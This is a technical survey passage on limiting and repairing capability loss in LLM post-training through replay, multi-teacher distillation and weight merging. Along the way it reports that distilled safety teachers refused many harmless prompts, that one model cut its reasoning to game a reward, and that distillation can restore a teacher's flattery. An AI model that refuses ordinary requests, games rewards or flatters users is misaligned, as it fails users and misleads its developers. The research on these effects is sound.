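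$$c_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad i_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}},$$

and multiplies the loss for objective $k$ by $\lambda_k$. $K$ is the number of objectives, and the temperature $T$ is 5. An objective that the model has finished learning has $c_k$ near 1 and $i_k$ near 0, so it gets little weight. This happened within about 50 steps to the reward for using the right answer format, while accuracy on the reasoning problems kept fluctuating and so got more weight.

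The formula gives less weight to a skill that the model is forgetting than to one it is learning, even though the method is meant to prevent forgetting. Phan and colleagues write that a high $c_k$ marks an objective that is slow to converge, but by their definition a high $c_k$ means that the loss is falling fast. If the loss on reasoning falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the loss on format stays the same, and the loss on a replayed skill rises from 0.5 to 1.0, their weights are about 1.19, 0.93 and 0.88, respectively.

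Even so, RECAP had the best results in most of the comparisons. These are scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Marking image regions (LISA) | Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | Visual mathematics (MathVerse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Replay, equal weights and KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 34.0 |
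| Smaller replay set | 64.8 | 35.5 | 37.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

Every version of replay prevented almost all of the loss on LISA, so replaying the data matters more here than how it is weighted. But with equal weights, replay lowered the mathematics score by 4.7 points compared with training on reasoning alone. RECAP avoided this drop, which is a little surprising because its weights stay close to equal with $T = 5$. An objective with $i_k = 0.3$ gets only 6% more weight than a stable one with the same $c_k$. Repeating the runs with several seeds would help show how much of RECAP's lead is real.

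Replayed tasks may also need different reward rules from the new ones. Phan and colleagues first gave a model the same reward for showing its reasoning on every task. The model soon learned to write almost no reasoning when marking image regions, where it apparently didn't help. The researchers then gave that reward only on tasks that benefit from reasoning.

All these results come from image tasks, and the method hasn't been shown to protect a text assistant's tone or refusals. For the study assistant, equal weights and a separate test for each replayed skill would be a sensible start. If one skill keeps getting worse, its weight should go up, but the RECAP formula might not raise it.

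### Mixing in safety examples

Adding safety examples to a stage takes little extra training because few seem to be needed. Yong and Bach made s1.1 refuse most harmful requests with 50 examples, about 5% of its training mix. It isn't clear how this carries over to larger stages. A stage with 100,000 examples would still need only about 50 if the number of safety examples is what matters, but about 5,000 if their share of the mix is. Zheng and colleagues restored refusals with only ten examples, which suggests that the number matters, but they added those examples after training on the damaging data had ended, so that data couldn't offset their effect.

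Replaying only refusals can teach a model to refuse too much. Suppose the replayed data include 200 chemistry questions that sound dangerous, 160 paired with refusals and 40 harmless ones paired with answers. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart fits the data best by refusing 80% of them. Adding more harmless questions with answers lowers that rate and can help the model learn the difference.

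Replaying safety data may have a drawback like the one in Song and colleagues' experiment, where training on unanswerable problems taught a model to admit ignorance but made it somewhat less accurate on ordinary mathematics. Because more safety data may reduce harmful answers but increase needless refusals, developers should report both for each amount they try.

General replay can't make a model safer than the checkpoint it preserves. None of Jupiter-N's nine datasets was specifically about safety. On AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, Jupiter-N's harm score was 53.8% with reasoning and 73.4% without, compared with Nemotron's 55.4% and 78.6%. Drayson counts this as an improvement in safety, but the differences are small for 110 tasks, and Jupiter-N still completed much of the harmful work. The evaluation also doesn't test whether the model refuses harmless requests.

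### Outdated responses and missing skills

Old responses can be worse than what the current model would write. Suppose the study assistant solved 60% of a set of equations after SFT and solves 90% after RLVR. If developers replayed unfiltered samples from the SFT checkpoint, 40% of them would have wrong answers. Developers can run the old samples through the checker and keep only the correct ones, or replay the prompts with their reward instead. For explanations and tone, which have no checker, they can generate new responses with the best recent checkpoint and compare a sample of them with the old ones. If a later stage deliberately changed a behaviour, such as the usual length of an answer, developers should leave out the old examples of that behaviour.

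Replay also mostly protects the abilities and behaviours covered by the replayed examples. In Drayson's small-model trials, replaying chats helped preserve instruction following but not school mathematics. A random sample of an old dataset may include too few examples of rare behaviours. If one in 1,000 of the study assistant's SFT examples is a refusal about nerve agents, a random replay set of 2,000 examples contains two of them on average, and about 13% of such sets contain none. Developers should set a minimum number of examples for each behaviour the model must keep, then sample the rest at random.

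A skill can get worse even when examples of it are replayed. Phan and colleagues replayed examples of reading text in images, but with equal weights the score on that skill was slightly lower than with no replay. The replayed examples may have differed too much from the test, or the drop may be noise. Tests after the stage therefore need to cover the replayed skills as well as the others, using questions that weren't in the replay set. When a skill has already been lost and nobody has suitable examples of it, an earlier checkpoint that still has the skill can act as a teacher.

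## Restoring lost capabilities by distilling earlier checkpoints

Suppose the study assistant solved equations well after RLVR but got worse at them in a later stage. If its developers saved the checkpoint from the end of RLVR, they can use it as a teacher instead of repeating that stage, and train the current model to match the checkpoint's probabilities on equations. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation does this for several abilities at once, with a different teacher for each.

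### Scoring each token against a teacher

The developers first test their saved checkpoints and pick the best one for each domain. These teachers stay fixed. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The current model, or student, writes responses to prompts from all the domains.
2. The training software sends each response to the teacher for that prompt's domain.
3. The teacher processes the response once and calculates the probability it would have given to each token. It writes nothing itself.
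4. The student's weights change, so that a token becomes more likely if the teacher gave it more probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it less.

For a token $y_t$ that follows the prompt and earlier tokens $s_t$, the signal is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid s_t).$$

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is $\log 2.5 \approx +0.92$. If there is only one other possible token, the teacher gives it 0.5 and the student gives it 0.8, so its signal is about $-0.47$. The student samples the first token 20% of the time and the second 80%, so the average signal is about $-0.19$. This average is always $-D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the two models agree.

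In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, which tends to limit forgetting and lets the teacher correct the student's current mistakes. Self-generated replay uses responses written by the old model, so it minimises the divergence in the opposite direction.

The signal is also denser than GRPO's, since a teacher can score each token, even when all attempts at a prompt fail. The method doesn't require a checker, so it works for chemistry explanations as well as equations. But the signal measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness, so the student gets no correction for mistakes the teacher would also have made.

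### Recovering mathematics in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Yang and colleagues used this method in the middle of Nemotron-Cascade 2's RL stages. Their loss has to deal with a practical problem. One system generates the responses and another updates the weights, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Let $\pi_{\text{inf}}$ be the student's probability in the sampling system and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ its probability in the training system. The loss is

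$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|V(y)|}\sum_{t\in V(y)} w_t\, a_t \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

where $V(y)$ is the set of response tokens used for training, $a_t$ uses the training system's probability for the student, and

$$w_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } 0.5 \le r_t \le 2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{inf}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

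$w_t$ and $a_t$ are constants in the gradient computation. If the sampling system gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the training system gives it 0.25, the sampler picks that token slightly too rarely, and a weight of 1.25 corrects for this. If the training system gives it 0.50, the ratio is 2.5 and the loss excludes the token. This keeps a few large differences between the systems from dominating an update.

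The SFT checkpoint, the oldest model in the sequence, served as the teacher for mathematics. Yang and colleagues had found that RL stages can make a model's outputs less varied and its reasoning shorter, which hurts its performance in mathematics. Before distillation, later training had lowered the AIME 2025 score from about 92% to 89.9%, a loss of less than one of the exam's 30 problems. In an experiment using only mathematics prompts, distillation brought the score back to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25.

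A second teacher came from the instruction-following and mixed RL stages that the student had just completed. The third was the SFT checkpoint after a separate run of RLHF. The student had never been through RLHF, so this teacher taught it something new. The table shows scores on ArenaHard v2, a test of open-ended responses.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
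| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation did better than RLHF on hard prompts and roughly matched it on creative writing in 52 steps, a third as many as RLHF took. Its steps were also smaller, with 512 responses each, compared with 2,048 in the model's main RLHF stage. But the 52 steps don't include the RLHF run that produced the teacher. Distillation therefore saves training for a team that already has a suitable checkpoint, but much less, if any, for a team that has to train one first.

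Gradients were much larger in the first steps of the stage than later, so the team raised the learning rate gradually, from $2\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ over 30 steps. Training usually converged after 40 to 50 steps.

### Teachers trained side by side

Developers can also use distillation to avoid a long sequence of fine-tuning stages. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained separate teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from one SFT checkpoint, then distilled all three into a fresh copy of that checkpoint. No teacher goes through another's training stage, so none can lose its skill there, and a failed run in one domain doesn't delay the others.

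They compared this with other ways of training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table shows the percentage of each teacher's improvement that the final model achieved.

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on all domains together | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| RL on one domain after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| SFT on the teachers' responses | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
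| Multi-teacher distillation | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

Distillation's lead over joint RL is weak evidence, because more than half of it comes from software engineering, where distillation solved eight more of 500 tasks in a single evaluation. Its lead over sequential RL is more convincing, though the sequential stages ran in only one order, and the mathematics score fell during the software engineering stage that followed.

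The distilled model matched its teachers in instruction following and software engineering after about 25,000 to 30,000 responses per domain. Joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 to get close. As with Nemotron-Cascade 2, the distillation figure excludes the responses used to train the teachers, about 150,000 to 175,000 each.

The team also applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. The student scored higher than its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. Its largest deficit was 2.2 points, on IFBench.

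### Teachers of a different origin

A stronger teacher can make a student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics but wasn't trained from the student's checkpoint. The student's divergence from this teacher started at about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original teacher.

One version of the distillation loss uses only the token that the student sampled, while another compares the student and teacher on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. With the usual teacher, both worked about equally well. With the external teacher, the first version lowered the AIME 2026 score from 54.5% to 51.6%, when the usual teacher would have raised it to 65.3%. With the second version, training collapsed at around step 18, and the model ended below 1% on both AIME tests. The model mostly kept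 its abilities in instruction following and software engineering, for which the usual teachers were still used.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the student repeatedly writing tokens to which the external teacher gives little probability. Nearly all of the training signal then discourages what the student wrote and rarely points to anything better, and the student's outputs become less varied. The experiment used only one teacher in one domain, and it can't separate the effect of the teacher's origin from that of its size. Still, it is a good reason to prefer a team's own earlier checkpoints, which are usually close to the current model, over a stronger model from elsewhere.

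### The stage in recent models

Several large models are now trained with a stage of this kind, but mostly for different purposes. The table follows Qiu's *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), except for the row on Nemotron-Cascade 2.

| Model | When distillation happens | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | After a sequence of stages | The final checkpoint of each earlier stage |
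| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Between RL stages | The SFT checkpoint, a later RL checkpoint and a separate RLHF model |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | After separate domain training | Domain experts, and the student itself |
| DeepSeek-V4 | In place of RL on mixed tasks | Domain experts |

GLM-5 comes closest to using distillation only for recovery, because every teacher is an earlier version of the model being repaired. Nemotron-Cascade 2 combines recovery with new skills, while MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 use distillation to combine experts. Including a frozen copy of the student's starting model among the teachers can protect abilities that no expert covers, because it pulls the student back if it drifts. Nemotron 3 Ultra, another NVIDIA model, also includes such a copy and has two distillation stages.

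In GLM-5, distillation is the last stage, so no later training can undo the recovery. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, RLHF and several more RL stages followed distillation, and any of them could weaken the model's mathematical ability again.

Qiu notes that the GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 reports don't compare repairing a sequence of fine-tuning stages at the end with combining experts in one stage. The use of distillation in these models shows that large developers find the method practical, but is not evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

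### Recovery at the end or replay along the way

Qiu made this comparison on a small scale and added replay. The student was a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. It learned in turn from five public experts in logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, all trained from the same checkpoint the student started from. Each stage consisted of 20 or 21 steps of distillation from the new expert.

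In the recovery runs, a final stage used the checkpoint saved after each domain's stage as the teacher for that domain. In the replay runs, each stage also included some old prompts, and the model from the end of the previous stage was the teacher for all of them. This form of replay needs only one old model at a time and no stored responses.

| Protection for earlier domains | Old models needed | Total steps | Average of 14 benchmarks |
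|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 104 | 42.9 |
| Replay, 7 steps per stage | The previous one | 132 | 46.7 |
| Replay, 7 steps per earlier domain | The previous one | 174 | 49.0 |
| Recovery stage at the end | One per stage | 139 | 48.6 |
| Replay (7 steps per stage) and recovery | One per stage | 167 | 49.1 |
| All five experts at once | All experts | 208 | 49.0 |

Differences of less than about 0.5 are within the evaluation noise, so the last four rows are practically equal. Doubling the number of steps in the recovery stage did not improve the result. Recovery added 5.8 points after the unprotected sequence but almost nothing after generous replay, which suggests that recovery restores much the same abilities that replay preserves.

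That result is a little surprising because the teacher in replay has been through every stage so far, so it could pass on its own capability losses, which would then build up. This didn't visibly happen over five short stages, but it might over more or longer ones.

Over a long sequence of stages, replay takes more training steps than a recovery stage. With 7 steps per earlier domain, replay over $K$ stages takes $7K(K-1)/2$ steps, which is 70 for five stages and 735 for 15. A recovery stage with 7 steps per domain takes 105 steps for 15 stages, but the developers have to keep all 15 checkpoints. Qiu suggests dividing a long sequence into segments and running a recovery stage after each. The model from the most recent recovery would then be the teacher for all the older domains, though Qiu didn't test this.

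Every stage in this study was a short distillation run on one small model, and the stages were tested in only one order. A long RL stage may cause a different kind of damage, so the near-tie between replay and recovery may not hold in that case.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as a cheaper alternative

Developers could instead have the teachers write responses once, keep the correct ones and use them for SFT. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, argue that this works about as well if developers tune it properly. They trained experts from four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and combined them in two sets. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered three tasks in which the model acts in an environment over many turns.

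They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and repeated each run with three seeds. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT recovered 98.2% of the experts' gains on the first set and 99.0% on the second, while on-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%. Across all four models, neither method was consistently better on the experts' own tasks.

On-policy distillation used 14.8 times as much compute as SFT on the first set (383 GPU-hours compared with 26) and 23.1 times as much on the second (416 compared with 18). Generating the student's responses took most of the time. The SFT figures exclude the compute used to generate the teachers' responses, but developers only need to generate those once and can reuse them in later runs.

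In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the best learning rates for SFT were about five times those for on-policy distillation, so using the same rate for both can put SFT at a disadvantage. Keeping only correct responses raised SFT's share of the experts' gains by 6.5 and 7.0 points on the two sets, but raised the on-policy methods' share by at most 1.6. Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten SFT, this time with better tuning and filtered data. The gap shrank in all four, falling from 8.8 points to 0.5 in one, but in another SFT was still 2.8 points behind.

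This probably explains some of the advantage that Ma and colleagues found over SFT. It also fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that SFT on data from an RL-trained version of the same model causes little forgetting.

Outside the experts' domains, there was a difference. Averaged over all the models and both sets, scores on other tasks fell by 3.6 points after SFT and 2.5 after on-policy distillation. The gap widened when Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter experts to teach the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

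| Method | Experts' gains recovered (%), mixed set | Experts' gains recovered (%), multi-turn set | Change on other tasks, mixed set | Change on other tasks, multi-turn set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.5 | 99.3 | −9.2 | −14.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 77.4 | 73.3 | −2.3 | −3.3 |

With SFT, the model learned more from the larger experts, but its other capabilities suffered much more damage. On-policy training didn't collapse here, so an unfamiliar teacher doesn't always cause the collapse that Ma and colleagues saw.

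Losses on other tasks matter more in recovery than in Xie and colleagues' study, which combined experts into the base model they came from. A recovery stage starts from the newest checkpoint, which has recent skills that it could lose and that the old teachers' responses don't cover. The study doesn't show how well SFT would work in that setting. But SFT on an old checkpoint's correct responses is a form of replay and uses a small fraction of the compute that on-policy distillation needs, so it is worth trying first, with on-policy distillation as the fallback if newer skills suffer.

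### Uneven recovery

An average can hide an ability that barely recovers. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) distilled three experts into a 3-billion-parameter model, which recovered only 35.6% of the experts' improvement. The model scored 1.9 points lower in mathematics and 6.2 points lower in instruction following than students that each learned from a single expert.

The main cause was response length. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the prompts, but their short responses supplied only 0.99% of the tokens that contributed to the gradient. NVIDIA had the same problem with short outputs in the SFT stage of Nemotron 3 Super. Gao and colleagues gave each domain a target share of the training signal and shifted the shares towards domains where the student was still far from its teacher. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before every update, because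 several updates used the same responses and the signal would otherwise go out of date. With both changes, recovery rose to 83.4%.

Yang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both used losses that average over each response first, so a short response counts as much as a long one. This may be one reason Ma and colleagues recovered so much more with the basic method.

Gao and colleagues tested whether their teachers disagreed and concluded that this was probably not the main problem. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) found more conflict in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on role-play, then tried to restore its general abilities with the original and role-play models as teachers. The two teachers' gradients mostly pointed in opposing directions. This is plausible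 because one teacher undoes part of what the other is meant to preserve, whereas Gao and colleagues' experts each taught a separate task.

The amount recovered differed widely between abilities:

| Benchmark | Original model | After role-play training | Standard distillation | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 61.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 79.5 | 31.5 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
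| IFEval (instructions) | 83.2 | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.4 |
| Arena, creative writing | 65.8 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 33.3 |

Science performance recovered fully, but creative writing barely improved. In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score had fallen from 84.7% to 49.0% after training on medical questions, and standard distillation left it at 48.1%. The choice of prompts may partly explain the poor recovery. The original model's post-training data weren't public, so the team used a public set of general prompts, which might not bring out every lost ability.

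Chen and colleagues train on the two teachers in separate updates, three for general recovery and then one for role-play, using only the responses where student and teacher differ most. Much of the improvement may come from the extra weight on general recovery, which gets three quarters of the updates and a doubled signal. Chen and colleagues credit the separate updates with reducing the conflict, but for small steps, alternating between two objectives has almost the same effect as adding them together.

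Sampling imposes another limit, because a student rarely writes the tokens it most needs to learn (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*). Suppose the study assistant has stopped refusing questions about nerve agents. It starts with a refusal 1% of the time and a helpful answer 95% of the time, while its teacher does so 90% and 5% of the time. A refusal would produce a strong signal of +4.5, but the student so rarely starts one that it learns mostly from its helpful openings, where the signal is −2.9.

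Liu and colleagues therefore sample extra responses at a higher temperature and keep those whose positive signals are at least as strong as in an ordinary response. They also drop some updates that conflict with the teacher's assessment of a token, such as those that would suppress a token to which the teacher assigns a high probability. Together, these changes raised the average score on general benchmarks by 4.5% after role-play training and 7.9% after medical training, compared with standard distillation. The second change is harder to justify in theory, because if the teacher gives a good token a probability of 30% and the student gives it 40%, the student has to lower its probability to match the teacher.

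### Restoring refusals along with their faults

Distillation rewards the model for writing whatever the teacher would have written, so it can restore the teacher's faults as well as its skills. If the study assistant's old mathematics checkpoint guesses when a problem has no answer, training on its probabilities may bring the guessing back. Distilling from an RLHF checkpoint that flatters users could likewise bring back flattery.

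Qiu's experiment shows that distilling from an earlier checkpoint can restore refusals that later training has removed, at least in a small model. After the unprotected sequence, the model's average safety score was 39.3, hardly above the 38.9 it had before any training. The recovery stage raised it to 53.6, and the model then responded safely to 95% of one set of harmful prompts.

However, the safety expert answered only 25% of a set of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. The original student had answered 89%, and the model after the unprotected sequence answered 95%. After recovery or generous replay, the models answered only 16% to 27%. Models trained with 7 replay steps per stage were more balanced, answering 71% to 83% of the harmless prompts and responding safely to 72% to 85% of the harmful ones in the same test.

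The ranking of the methods depends on what counts as safe. Recovery ranked above light replay in the main average, but light replay scored higher when Qiu gave equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Half of the safety prompts in this study were harmless, but this didn't prevent over-refusal. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's responses rather than from stored answers, so a teacher that refuses harmless questions will push the student to refuse them too. Adding harmless prompts only helps if their teacher answers them well.

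Most of the other evidence on recovery is about capabilities. Ma, Gao, Xie and their colleagues tested models on benchmarks for skills such as mathematics, code, instruction following and acting in environments, but not for refusals or honesty. A high recovery rate in those studies therefore does not show whether safety behaviour came back.

The developers of the study assistant should therefore test each candidate teacher for its faults as well as its skill. A safety teacher needs to refuse questions about nerve agents and still explain how to store bleach. If no single checkpoint does both, they could send harmful prompts to one that refuses reliably and harmless prompts that resemble them to an earlier one that answers them. This might avoid the excessive refusals, but the developers would need to test it separately, because the student still has to learn to tell the two kinds of prompt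 apart.

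## Merging the weights of checkpoints

Distillation combines checkpoints through further training, but developers can also combine them by arithmetic on the weights, which needs no training data or GPU. If the study assistant's explanations got worse during RLVR, its developers could average the checkpoints from before and after that stage, in the hope of keeping most of the quality of the earlier explanations and most of the gains from RLVR.

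The simplest method is linear interpolation. If $\theta_{\text{old}}$ holds the weights before a stage and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ the weights after it, the merged model is

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the old checkpoint and at $\alpha = 1$ the new one.

If developers have several specialised models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, all trained from the same base $\theta_b$, they can add up the changes that each training run made:

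$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_b + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta_i - \theta_b).$$

This is called task arithmetic, and its basic form has $\lambda = 1$. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.53 in a mathematics model and 0.48 in a chemistry model. The merged weight is 0.51. If both models had raised it to 0.53, the merged weight would be 0.56, which is further from the base than either model moved it, so developers may need a smaller $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/k$ the formula gives the plain average of the models, which keeps only $1/k$ of each model's change. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) notes that why such methods succeed is still poorly understood.

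Two popular variants drop some of the weight changes before adding them. TIES keeps the largest changes, then drops any of these whose sign disagrees with the majority. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

### When the midpoint is better and when it is worse

In the earlier one-weight model, with losses $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, the combined loss is 1 for either specialised model and 0.5 at their midpoint. Averaging the two models therefore halves the combined loss and gives the same result as joint training, without any further training. But the averaged model is worse at each skill than the model that specialised in it.

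With more weights, merging usually can't match joint training, because it only reaches points on the line between the checkpoints. In the earlier example with the losses $(a-1)^2$ and $(a+b)^2$, sequential training goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$ and ends with a combined loss of 0.25. The best point on that line, at $\alpha = 0.8$, has a combined loss of 0.2, while joint training reaches 0.

Averaging can also produce a model much worse than either checkpoint if there is a loss barrier between them. For example, the loss $16\,\theta^2(1-\theta)^2$ is 0 for checkpoints at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$, but 1 for their average at $\theta = 1/2$.

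Barriers arise in neural networks because different weights can compute the same function. A network that multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2$ gives the same output with the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, but their average is $(0, 0)$, which always outputs zero. Averaging causes much less error when the two solutions are close together. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1.25, 0.8)$ also give the same product, and their average gives 1.0125, an error of about 1%. Checkpoints that share a starting point and haven't moved far from it should therefore be safer to merge.

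### Averaging across RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared interpolation with other ways to limit the loss of abilities during preference training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat data and then trained it to be helpful and harmless. Their main algorithm sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

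Each method has a setting that controls the tradeoff between reward and retained ability, such as the strength of a penalty or the value of $\alpha$, so methods are compared by how much of the old ability they keep at the same reward. Interpolation kept more than nearly all the others, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, low-rank adapters and distillation from the old checkpoint. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when replay used four times as much pretraining text as there was RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that this amount of text was still too small, since it was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

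They then divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input raised both the reward and the scores on old tasks. They argue that chat and translation rely on similar low-level features, such as good representations of words. If two checkpoints use different features for the same purpose, a model that combines them is less likely to fail. Their proof covers a simple classifier with one layer of features, so it supports this explanation but doesn't guarantee that it holds for language models.

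This led them to give each block its own $\alpha$. They fixed the average of the three values and searched for the combination with the highest reward. On two public 7-billion-parameter models, this raised every score slightly:

| Model | Win rate in chat (%) | Reading comprehension (F1) | Common sense (%) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
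| The same, averaged by block | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| The same, averaged by block | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

More blocks didn't help. With six or nine, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, probably because the search overfitted the reward.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Under their formula, the merged model is 20% RLHF checkpoint and 80% SFT checkpoint. It would be surprising if so little of the RLHF change kept all of its benefit, so developers have good reason to test other values before using this one.

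### Merging at every training step

Merging checkpoints once, after training, does not always preserve the gain in reward. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, trained three chat models with DPO and merged each result with its starting checkpoint. On both Qwen models, all three merging methods tested lowered the score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses.

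They therefore tried merging during training. Let $\tau = \theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_b$ be the change that SFT made to the pretrained weights, and $\Delta^{(t)}$ the update that the optimiser proposes at step $t$. Their OnDARE method uses

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta^{(t)}) + \alpha\,F(\tau),$$

where $F$ keeps a random share of the entries and sets the rest to zero. Each step thus combines what preference training wants with a small push in the direction of SFT. The table gives changes relative to ordinary DPO, first in the average of 12 benchmarks and then in the AlpacaEval score.

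| Model | One-off linear merge | One-off DARE merge | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | +0.2 / −0.96 | +0.2 / −0.72 | +0.5 / +0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −0.2 / −1.65 | +0.2 / −1.59 | +1.1 / +0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | −1.2 / +0.02 | +0.5 / +0.18 | +1.3 / +1.57 |

OnDARE did best, but these experiments provide little evidence about repairing forgetting, because there was hardly any to repair. Ordinary DPO left the smallest model's benchmark average unchanged at 41.8 and raised the other two models' averages by 1.1 and 0.3 points. Some individual abilities did get worse, such as the smallest model's score on agent tasks, which fell from 70.8 to 67.5 with DPO and by another 1.7 points with OnDARE. When the preference loss was IPO instead, OnDARE also lowered the benchmark average, from 58.1 to 57.0.

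It isn't clear why the method works. In tests on the smallest model, benchmark results were best with $\alpha = 5\times10^{-7}$, which adds at most 0.05% of the SFT change over 1,000 steps. The addition also doesn't shrink as the model moves further in that direction, so it doesn't pull the model back to the SFT checkpoint as a penalty on drift would. Randomly dropping parts of each update may account for some of the benefit, although a baseline that does only this gained less on the 1.8- and 8-billion-parameter models.

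Online merging also has to keep $\tau$ in memory throughout training, which takes another 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each.

### Failures with code and reasoning models

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* reports much worse results. Harmon and colleagues merged each of three 7-billion-parameter models with its starting checkpoint, using 20% of one and 80% of the other. The table gives accuracy in percent, after their correction for guessing. Some entries are ranges because the totals differ slightly between comparisons.

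| Later checkpoint | Earlier parent | Later parent | Merge, 80% earlier | Merge, 80% later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 66.1 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.0 | 54.0 | 53–54 | 55–56 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 64–68 | 64–67 | 31.7 | 24.9 |

The merges with OpenThinker3 collapsed, often repeating words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer. Compared with OpenThinker3, they lost 28% to 33% of the items and gained only 2% to 4%. Even a merge with 80% of its weight on the starting checkpoint lost about half its accuracy, which is what a high barrier between two good checkpoints would produce.

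OpenThinker-7B, also a reasoning model, merged fairly well. The merge weighted 80% toward the earlier checkpoint scored higher overall than either original model. In mathematics it scored 70.1%, compared with 65.3% for the earlier checkpoint and 72.1% for OpenThinker, so it kept most of the gain from reasoning training. Harmon and colleagues still count this as moderate forgetting because the merged model got 6.6% of all items wrong that OpenThinker had answered correctly, although it also corrected OpenThinker's answers on 12.1%.

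The result for the code model is harder to interpret. Harmon and colleagues write that even small mixes with the base model degraded performance, but the linear merge with 80% weight on the later checkpoint had no net loss. Compared with that checkpoint, it lost 9.5% of all items and gained 10.0%. The clear damage came from merges using spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. These scored only 44% to 50%. Such a large gap between the two methods is odd, because the arc and the line almost coincide when two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction.

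The labels may also be wrong. In seven of eight categories, the accuracies listed for the two parents match the ones the paper gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The experiment may therefore have merged checkpoints from before and after instruction tuning, rather than from before and after training on code.

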